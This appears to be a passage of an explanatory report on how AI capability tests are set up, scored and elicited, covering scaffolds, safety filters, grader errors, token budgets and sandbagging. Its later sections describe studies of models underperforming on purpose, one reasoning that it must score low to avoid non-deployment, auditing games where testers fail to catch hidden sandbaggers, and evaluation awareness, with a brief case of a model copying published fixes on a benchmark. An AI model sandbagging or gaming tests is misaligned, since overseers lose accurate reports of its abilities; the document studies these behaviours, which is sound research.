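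For Terminal-Bench, Segato recommends capping resources at about three times the specified amount, which removes most of the crashes without making the tasks easier. This cap is sensible for comparing models, but the uncapped score seems more relevant to a threshold about dangerous abilities, because an attacker can rent a bigger computer.

Time limits can have the same effect as memory limits. Terminal-Bench used Segato's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours. With that limit, leading models rarely ran out of time, and most of the remaining errors were refusals and answers that exceeded the permitted length.

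Testers sometimes drop tasks they cannot run. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be just under 67%.

A test environment can also inflate scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the model had looked up the published fix. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. This kind of leak can make a model appear to have crossed a threshold when it hasn't, which is the opposite of the error the memory limits can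 cause.

### Filters that answer in the model's place

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safety filters. The filters screen each prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt never reaches Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Outside developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they choose to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt. Testers therefore had to decide how to score a blocked task.

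On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when the tester Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions, and 55.6% when blocked questions counted as failures. That moved it from second place to 94th. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, counted Opus 4.8's answers in its overall index and found that Fable 5 rerouted to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks.

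The filters can also change after release. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5% for the June version on a software engineering test. After the model returned in July with a new cybersecurity filter, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where the score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for building and connecting systems fell only 2 points, and the score on a separate test of office work hardly changed.

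Opus 4.8 had scored about 44% on the debugging tasks. If its answers to blocked tasks counted, and those tasks were of average difficulty, the filter must have rerouted about three quarters of all the tasks to cause that drop. If blocked tasks scored zero, blocking about 28% of the tasks would have been enough. Nobody can infer the model's ability from the score without knowing which scoring rule applied.

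Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to see how each rule affects the score. Vals AI ran the September version on SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Older Claude models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Vals AI published the first two scores below, and the third follows from its counts.

| Treatment of the 195 rerouted tasks | Successes | Score |
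|---|---|---|
| Count the result, whichever model produced it | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Leave out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

None of the three measures the score Fable 5.1 would have had without the filter. The third comes closest, but the filter did not choose tasks at random, so the ones it let through may have been easier or harder than the rest. Without some assumption about the blocked tasks, we can only say that the unfiltered score lies between 10.7% (if the model would have failed them all) and 85.1% (if it would have solved them all).

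A filter can also react to the wording of a task. In tests by the web software project Ruby on Rails (2026), Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair job that read like a penetration test report. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. Three attempts is a small sample, but the results are consistent with a model or filter mistaking ordinary maintenance for an attack.

The threshold determines which score matters. A score measured with filters on helps in judging what the public can do with the product, as long as the filters work. It is nearly useless for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what the model could do inside the company without filters. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train not to refuse. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 in a simulated influence campaign. Outside testers usually cannot test such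 a version, so filters distort their scores most on the most dangerous subjects.

### Mistakes by the grader

Graders make errors in both directions. In an audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some automatic tests required details that were not in the instructions, so they failed working solutions. Others checked too little and passed incomplete ones.

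If a grader wrongly passes a share a of the failed attempts and wrongly fails a share b of the successful ones, a model with a true success rate of p will on average score

measured rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose Heron's true rate is exactly 60%, the cutoff, and its grader wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly fails 15% of successes. The expected score is 53%, however many networks the developer builds. To undo the error, the developer can have people check a sample of attempts by hand, estimate a and b, and compute

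p = (measured rate − a)/(1 − a − b).

This works only if the rates are right for the model in question. A more capable model may find more loopholes, which raises a. It may also find more unusual solutions that a strict grader rejects, which raises b.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Across 19 agents (models with their scaffolds), repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. The faulty version would still have worked reasonably well for choosing the best coding agent, but not for checking whether an agent had passed a fixed threshold, because its scores were too low.

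Changing what counts as success can change how models rank as well as their scores. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for the same software tasks. On the basic score, GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5%. On the other, which adds an AI judge's opinion of the code's quality and some design requirements, Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9%. Both scores can be accurate because they measure different things.

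The choice of grader matters when a threshold concerns useful work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) considers whether automatic grading makes models look more useful than they are. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people about an hour, yet in a METR trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. One possible explanation is that models do better on work that a program can check.

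Human graders avoid some of these problems but introduce others, such as disagreement. The chemists gave Mythos 5.1 ratings of 3, 3 and 0. People agree more when the question is narrower. Hua and colleagues had human annotators judge whether the answers to each question under 12 prompts were correct, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under every prompt.

### Reporting a range of set-ups

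Sclar and colleagues proposed that testers report the lowest and highest scores across plausible prompt formats instead of a single number. Testers could do the same for the rest of the set-up. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what to record: the model version, how the testers gained access to it, its settings and tools, the computing budget and hardware, and who or what did the grading. Current practice falls well short of this. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that AI companies often report the same test with different versions, tools or settings.

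Testers should decide on the list of set-ups before they see any scores, and include only those that someone might sensibly use. A set-up that crashes the grader belongs in a bug report. Running every combination of model and scaffold several times then makes it possible to separate the causes, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for medical tasks:

variation in scores = model + scaffold + interaction + repeated runs.

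The interaction term shows whether a scaffold suits some models better than others. If it is large, the best scaffold for last year's model may not be the best for this year's.

The range of scores across set-ups should also be compared with the range that chance alone would produce. Suppose ten set-ups are equally good and the developer tests each on a different set of 40 tasks, with a success rate near 50%. On average, the best score would be about 24 points above the worst and about 12 points too high. The developer can avoid this overestimate by choosing the best set-up on one group of tasks and measuring it again on another.

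Suppose Heron's developer does all this with several hundred new networks and gets success rates of 46% with a basic scaffold, 57% after adding better tools, 64% after also adding more memory, and 71% after also extending the time limit. The cutoff is 60%, so Heron passes in two set-ups and fails in two, and its average is 59.5%. Whether Heron has reached 60% depends on the set-up, and a larger test would not change that. The forecasters who gave a 70% chance of a crossing were partly predicting which software somebody else would choose months later.

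A threshold about misuse should be judged by the score from the best set-up a plausible attacker could put together, which here is probably 71%. A threshold about automating the company's own research should be judged by the score with the tools its staff actually have. Either way, the framework has to specify the scaffold, the time and computing limits, whether filters are on, how many attempts are allowed and how the grading works.

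Fixing all of that in advance makes a forecast easy to check, but the threshold can stop reflecting the danger. If Heron's framework had specified the basic scaffold, the model would stay below the threshold even while attackers used better scaffolds. The developer could instead fix the procedure for choosing a set-up, such as using whichever of several public scaffolds does best on separate practice tasks at the time of testing. Forecasters would then know that they had to predict progress in scaffolds as well as in models.

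There should also be a rule for handling repairs made to the benchmark after the forecast. Terminal-Bench's rule is to rerun the model if the tasks or computing environment change, and to regrade the saved attempts if only the grader changes. A developer that keeps those attempts can report scores from both the original grader, which the forecasters knew about, and the corrected one.

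## How much ability does a test miss when too little effort goes into drawing it out?

Heron's best set-up got it into 71% of the networks, but the testers tried only four set-ups. A fifth, with a better scaffold, might have reached 80%. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the performance that a test fails to draw out:

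elicitation gap = best obtainable score − score obtained.

If 80% was the best obtainable score, the gap was 9 points for the best of the four set-ups and 34 points for the basic scaffold. In practice, testers can't calculate this gap because they see only the score they obtained. They have to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as how fast the score was still rising when they stopped.

### From better prompts to further training

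Testers usually begin with methods that take little effort. They improve the prompt, for instance by adding solved examples or asking the model to break the problem into parts. They give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access. Then they build a scaffold that lets the model check its own work or has several copies of it criticise each other. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, lists these techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers also record the attempts that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

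Extra attempts are another cheap method. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task 10% of the time would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The same calculation overestimates results on a whole test, because the model can't solve some tasks however often it tries. For the coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, the calculation gives 88% over five attempts, but the agent actually solved 52.9%.

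Extra attempts also help most when somebody can tell which one worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so even the 9.3-point gain is an overestimate. Feedback on whether an attempt worked is immediate when breaking into a network but may take days when growing a virus.

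Testers can let one attempt run longer instead of starting again. They measure its length in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When an attempt outgrows the amount of text the model can handle, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two approaches at totals from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Extending an attempt improved performance more per token up to a point, after which starting new attempts improved it more. A tester who only extends a single attempt can therefore miss performance that new attempts would have shown with the same number of tokens.

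Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task, is the most powerful method and the hardest to interpret, because it may teach an ability instead of revealing one. Prompts raise a milder form of the same problem. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself, brings it out. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional French translator but could not include a French dictionary.

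An early attempt to measure all these gains in one unit came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score once somebody has enhanced it, and a model without the enhancement would need C′ to reach the same score. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

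Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a 5-fold increase, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the gains are also no longer available. Asking a model to think step by step was worth more than a 9-fold increase on many tests, but developers now train models to reason like that without being asked.

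### Why the error runs mostly one way

Trying another method can only raise a model's best known score or leave it unchanged. Chance can raise or lower a score, but too little effort can only lower it, as it did in the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws. A reported score is therefore close to a lower bound on what the model can do in the test.

The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so it can overstate ability. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for this as well as for the underestimate from a single run. METR (2026) saw the same kind of luck when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. It recorded each agent's best result so far, which could only improve. When METR re-ran the final versions, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

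A high score can also overstate what the model can do outside the test. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass its automatic tests. More elicitation does not fix this and may make it worse, because an agent with a larger budget has more chances to find a solution that satisfies only the grader.

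### Whose best performance?

How well a model can score depends on who is trying to draw out its abilities. In tests for misuse, testers need as much skill, time and money as the attackers they represent. A team of full-time specialists probably outclasses a lone criminal, but it does not outclass an intelligence service, or everyone who might spend the next two years improving a model with public weights. AISI therefore considers how kinds of attacker differ in skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power.

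Other thresholds concern what the model might do in ordinary use without being asked, such as disabling the software that monitors it. A good team of stand-in attackers isn't enough to test for this. The testers need the model to perform at least as well in the test as it would in any situation it might encounter in use. It might fall short because it has learned to avoid tasks that look harmful, because it copies how a person would approach the problem even though it has a better way, or because it underperforms deliberately.

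Testers can fine-tune a helpful-only version of the model on the dangerous task to draw out more of its ability. This works if the training penalises weak performance, which requires people who can demonstrate or at least recognise strong performance. For a task like slipping a hidden message past a monitor, the model's best strategy may be one no human would think of. Human demonstrations would then teach it a worse strategy, and the test could understate the danger despite a great deal of effort.

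### Abilities hidden on purpose

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need to know in advance how much ability a model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, one coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like a model a seventh of its size. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, and compared the results with the scores the models got when given it.

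Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks where the model had to write a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one carries less information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password.

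The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Examples from a weaker model raised performance above the weaker model's level but often left it well below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which the company fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

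Reinforcement learning without any good demonstrations recovered most of the ability in coding. It did much worse in mathematics, because the model started out imitating a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a correct solution to learn from. Reinforcement learning could have the same difficulty recovering a dangerous ability that a model almost never shows by default.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to reach by training the models so that their internal activity was disrupted when the password was missing. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from these models, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do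 it.

Both studies support fine-tuning, but they probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the task just before locking them, so the ability was easy to recover. When they locked small models from the start of training instead, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Password-locked models also cover only abilities that a prompt could bring out, so they can't show how much a new tool would add.

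### What extra spending buys

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns the budget for each task. AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens).

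AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings in tokens. At that rate, the model would pass a 20% threshold at roughly 14 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 2 million would have missed the crossing to save a few dollars per attempt. AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though the total adds up over many tasks and repeats.

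Token budgets have an even larger effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best models complete 80% of the time. This horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had found that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower budget, so the larger budget made as much difference as about 13 months of progress.

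The effect is so large because long tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a forecaster who extrapolates from older models tested with few tokens will tend to predict a crossing too late.

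The gains vary by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual published budget for five tests with a larger one and averaged the results over six models. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which puts the gains on a common scale.

| Test | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
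| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Judged by the raw gains, Terminal-Bench looks almost as flat as SWE-Bench Pro. But its budget grew by little more than a third, and per tenfold increase it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. (The FrontierMath figure is itself rough, because it rests on 12 problems.) McFadyen and colleagues check for this by measuring the slope at the point where the test stopped:

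slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2).

They call a curve nearly flat if its slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six models' curves were steeper than that at 10 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models' curves were still too steep to count as nearly flat at 50 million, so those scores are lower bounds.

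A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate, probably because it was spending its tokens on unproductive approaches. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped agents with those same hacking challenges but did not meaningfully help them investigate attacks as defenders.

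Studies also disagree about how long performance keeps improving as a model is given more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau up to 100 million tokens in a simulated attack on a company network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and this took no particular skill from the person running the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau in every period it examined. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation when the model is used. Both findings can be right, because where performance levels off depends on the task and the model. In later tests on the same simulated network, an old model levelled off because it was stuck, and a new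 one because it had completed most of the attack.

A small budget can also overstate a model's ability when the threshold compares it with people. In METR's experiment on speeding up training, people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Agents do relatively well on small budgets and fall behind on large ones, so METR calculated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people make equal progress. With more than $10,000 spent per run, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved lasting improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and that the tests did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5. A test that stopped at $1,000 could have shown an agent outperforming human researchers even though it would have fallen behind them at $10,000.

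A single score is a poor summary when performance is still rising. Testers often report the score at which performance levels off, but METR (2026) notes in a review of such measures that this score is undefined if the curve never levels off. Reporting the whole curve avoids this problem.

### Do developers try hard enough?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accuses developers of doing too little to draw out their models' abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Meta relied on hacking tests, and other researchers later raised the success rate on one set of them from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, and later about 0.72 after allowing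 for several attempts.

Stein-Perlman concedes that these examples are cherry-picked, and they don't all show the same failing. DeepMind's score rose because the company changed how it counted attempts. Anthropic stated in its report that its RE-Bench scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, so test conditions may account for part of the gap between the scores. But it did not explain the gap, so readers can't judge how much ability the test missed. Anthropic had also planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning sensibly that somebody could probably make such a model much more reliable. It later reported results from a single attempt.

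Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told students that safety evaluations are "broken". In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) says that these evaluations typically use less than $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million, and proposes that testers project their results to higher budgets. Projecting from $100 to $10 million would be fragile, because it takes almost 17 doublings and nobody has tested whether the gain per doubling stays constant over anything like that range. At 5.4 points per doubling, the model in AISI's example would go from 5% to about 95%. A projection over two or three doublings is much safer, and is often enough to show that a model is near a threshold.

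A low token limit is defensible for some purposes. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens when tracking time horizons because without it the models succeeded too often for the horizons to be calculated. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. A result obtained under that limit would be misleading as evidence that a model is below a threshold, and a developer that would rather not find that its model has crossed one has a reason to use it that way.

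Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that testers have missed something. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, and that METR's time horizons therefore miss much of the recent progress. But when METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in those products, neither product did better than METR's own scaffolds. The products may still be better for everyday work, but METR's scaffold does not seem to have lowered the measured time horizons of these two models.

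### Crossings after release

A model's abilities can grow while its weights stay the same. Part of the elicitation gap at release is performance that testers could have obtained that day with more effort. If that performance would have taken the model over the threshold, the test missed a crossing. The rest of the gap depends on tools and methods not yet invented. If those take the model over the threshold a year later, the tests at release may still have been sound.

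Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that because enhancements cost so little compared with training, many people besides the developer can produce them, and the developer may not anticipate them. They suggested a safety buffer, with protections applying at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can also retest the model as scaffolds improve and restrict access if necessary, but it can't restrict access to copies that it has published or that somebody has stolen.

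Falling prices can produce a late crossing even without new tools. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. For a budget that stays the same, a simple estimate of the delay is

time to crossing = time for prices to halve × (cutoff − current score) / gain per doubling.

Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of tasks at $100 per task, its success rate rises 4 percentage points with each doubling of computation, and the cutoff is 60%. Reaching the cutoff takes 2.5 doublings, so an attacker willing to pay about $570 per task can reach it immediately. If prices halve every six months, an attacker paying $100 per task can reach it in 15 months.

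Heron's forecasters gave a 70% chance of crossing "by the end of June" without specifying the test conditions. A checkable forecast would give the probability that, by 30 June, Heron breaks into at least 24 of the 40 networks with the best public scaffold available on that date, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt, five attempts per network and no fine-tuning. The forecasters could add a probability for the same weights and networks a year later, with whatever scaffolds and prices then exist. This second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the old methods will still be available. The difference between the two is the forecasters' estimate of the chance of a crossing after release.

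## Can a model underperform on purpose, and would testers know?

Better scaffolds and bigger budgets draw out a model's ability only if the model is trying to succeed. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. In June, Heron broke into 19 of the 40 networks, and testers could not tell from the score alone why it failed on the other 21. It might have lacked the skill or needed better tools. It might have refused some of the tasks, which the testers could have found out by reading its answers. Or it might have been able to break in with the tools it had, but made mistakes on purpose that looked like honest ones.

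It is hard to prove that a model meant to fail, so researchers mostly study conditional underperformance, in which a model does worse in some situations than it can do in others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might hide a dangerous ability for strategic reasons. A developer might train a model to stop refusing and end up with one that complies but still performs below its ability. A dishonest developer might train a model to fool outside evaluators. Only the strategic case requires the model to have a plan, but in any of these cases a test could miss that the model had crossed a threshold.

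### Why a larger test does not help

Chance raises a score about as often as it lowers it, wherever the cutoff happens to be. Sandbagging lowers the score of precisely those models that would have passed. If p is the success rate a model could achieve, and t is a rate safely below the cutoff that it aims for instead, then

expected score = p if p is below the cutoff, and t if p is at or above it.

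Suppose Heron can break into 70% of networks and the cutoff is 60%, but Heron fails on purpose often enough to succeed only half the time. In a test on 40 networks, it would reach the cutoff about 94% of the time if it tried its best. When it fails on purpose, it still reaches the cutoff by luck about 13% of the time. With 400 networks, that happens less than once in 10,000 tests. The larger test measures the faked success rate more precisely, so testers are more likely to conclude wrongly that Heron is below the cutoff.

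Sandbagging also makes scores just below the cutoff suspicious. A developer with results from many models could check whether unusually many scores fall just below the cutoff and unusually few just above it, because models that aren't sandbagging would have no reason to avoid that higher range. A single result can't reveal this pattern, and a model that scores 57% against a cutoff of 60% may just be slightly too weak to reach it. A sandbagging model could also avoid suspicion by aiming well below the cutoff. It would need a rough idea of where the cutoff is, but developers publish some of their cutoffs, and later models may learn them in training.

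### Models told to fail

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues tested whether language models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when asked to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, reports that the researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily answered correctly under other instructions. The researchers also trained models to underperform selectively, and Taylor and colleagues cite their work as evidence that models can adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system's.

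These experiments showed that models could sandbag when someone wanted them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a later experiment that came closer to showing a model sandbagging to achieve a goal. The researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that rule, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform, so anyone who read the reasoning could detect the sandbagging. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason to fail, so we can't infer from the result how often a model would sandbag in an ordinary test.

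### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest to find out whether testers can catch a sandbagging model that leaves no such confession. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, some of them sandbaggers. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. The red team could unlock each sandbagger's full performance with a password, which proved it had the ability.

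In a trial game with simple models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so that their mistakes looked natural. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, and then another 80 in which it could train them. The percentages below are its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

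| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To get a model right, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and 50% or less for a harmless model. It got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team probably exaggerated its percentages, because the rules rewarded confident accusations. Chance could also explain the low scores, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none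 right about 19% of the time, and two or fewer right half the time. With so few models and a single blue team, Taylor and colleagues do not estimate how often such methods would succeed in general.

The games are more informative about which methods worked. Reading transcripts was not enough to catch Cedar, and it made harmless models look suspicious. An AI agent helping with the reading suspected Baobab, which was not sandbagging, because it had scored 49.9% on a science test, and a score so close to half might mean that the model was choosing how often to fail. The blue team even suspected Yew, which was a copy of the weak model it was using as its trusted baseline. The team had expected Yew to be more capable, so it took Yew's poor performance as a sign of hidden ability.

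Varying the prompt did little better. The blue team expected changes in instructions to improve sandbaggers' scores more than honest models' scores, but Cedar improved less than some of the honest models. Prompts that seemed random could also raise an honest model's score, and the team never found a principled way to tell which gains indicated sandbagging.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, were more promising. The blue team trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and Cedar's scores were clearly elevated on many tests. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, so it cleared Cedar despite good evidence against it.

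The most effective method was to fine-tune the model on one correct worked example from the test in question. This recovered the full performance of both sandbaggers, though the researchers only confirmed this for Oak after the game, because the blue team had run out of time. Fine-tuning also raised some honest scores, including Baobab's on the science test by 10 points. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had been underperforming. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Training on a different test helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but would not have detected Oak's sandbagging.

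A developer checking a threshold often doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging. If the model passes the cutoff after fine-tuning, the developer knows that its weights can reach that level with a little training, which is what matters if someone steals them. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging for now, while researchers look for reliable ways to detect it. The training still requires a good demonstration of the dangerous task, and one may not exist.

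It is unclear whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' models did not reason their way to underperforming, so the blue team had no plans to read. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write down its plan, as the mathematics model did. But it might also resist the fine-tuning, and password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the tests had clear right answers. Open-ended work such as planning an attack gives a model more room to do slightly worse without anyone noticing.

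### Knowing that it is a test

To sandbag only on tests, a model has to distinguish them from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The model may state this in its output or reasoning, or the recognition may be detectable only in its internal activity.

Recent models show a good deal of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In Anthropic's automated audits of model behavior, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

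A score of 6 requires internal evidence that connects the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made, though that choice could be harmless, such as mentioning that the scenario looks artificial. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Ideally, the model would show "evaluation invariance", meaning that it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended character.

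A model that recognises a test may simply do its best, as most people do in an exam. Many capability tests are also impossible to mistake for anything else. If a model recognised a set of multiple-choice virology questions as a test every time, that would be no sign of sandbagging. The effect on a score depends on two quantities:

change in score = share of attempts in which the model recognises the test × average change that recognition causes.

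If a model recognised 43% of tasks as tests and scored 10 percentage points lower on those tasks as a result, its overall score would fall by 4.3 points. If recognition had no effect on performance, the score would stay the same even if the model recognised every task. Testers can't measure the effect of recognition just by comparing attempts in which the model suspected a test with those in which it did not, because the tasks that look most artificial may also be easier or harder than the rest. A better method would be to give the model the same tasks in more and less realistic versions.

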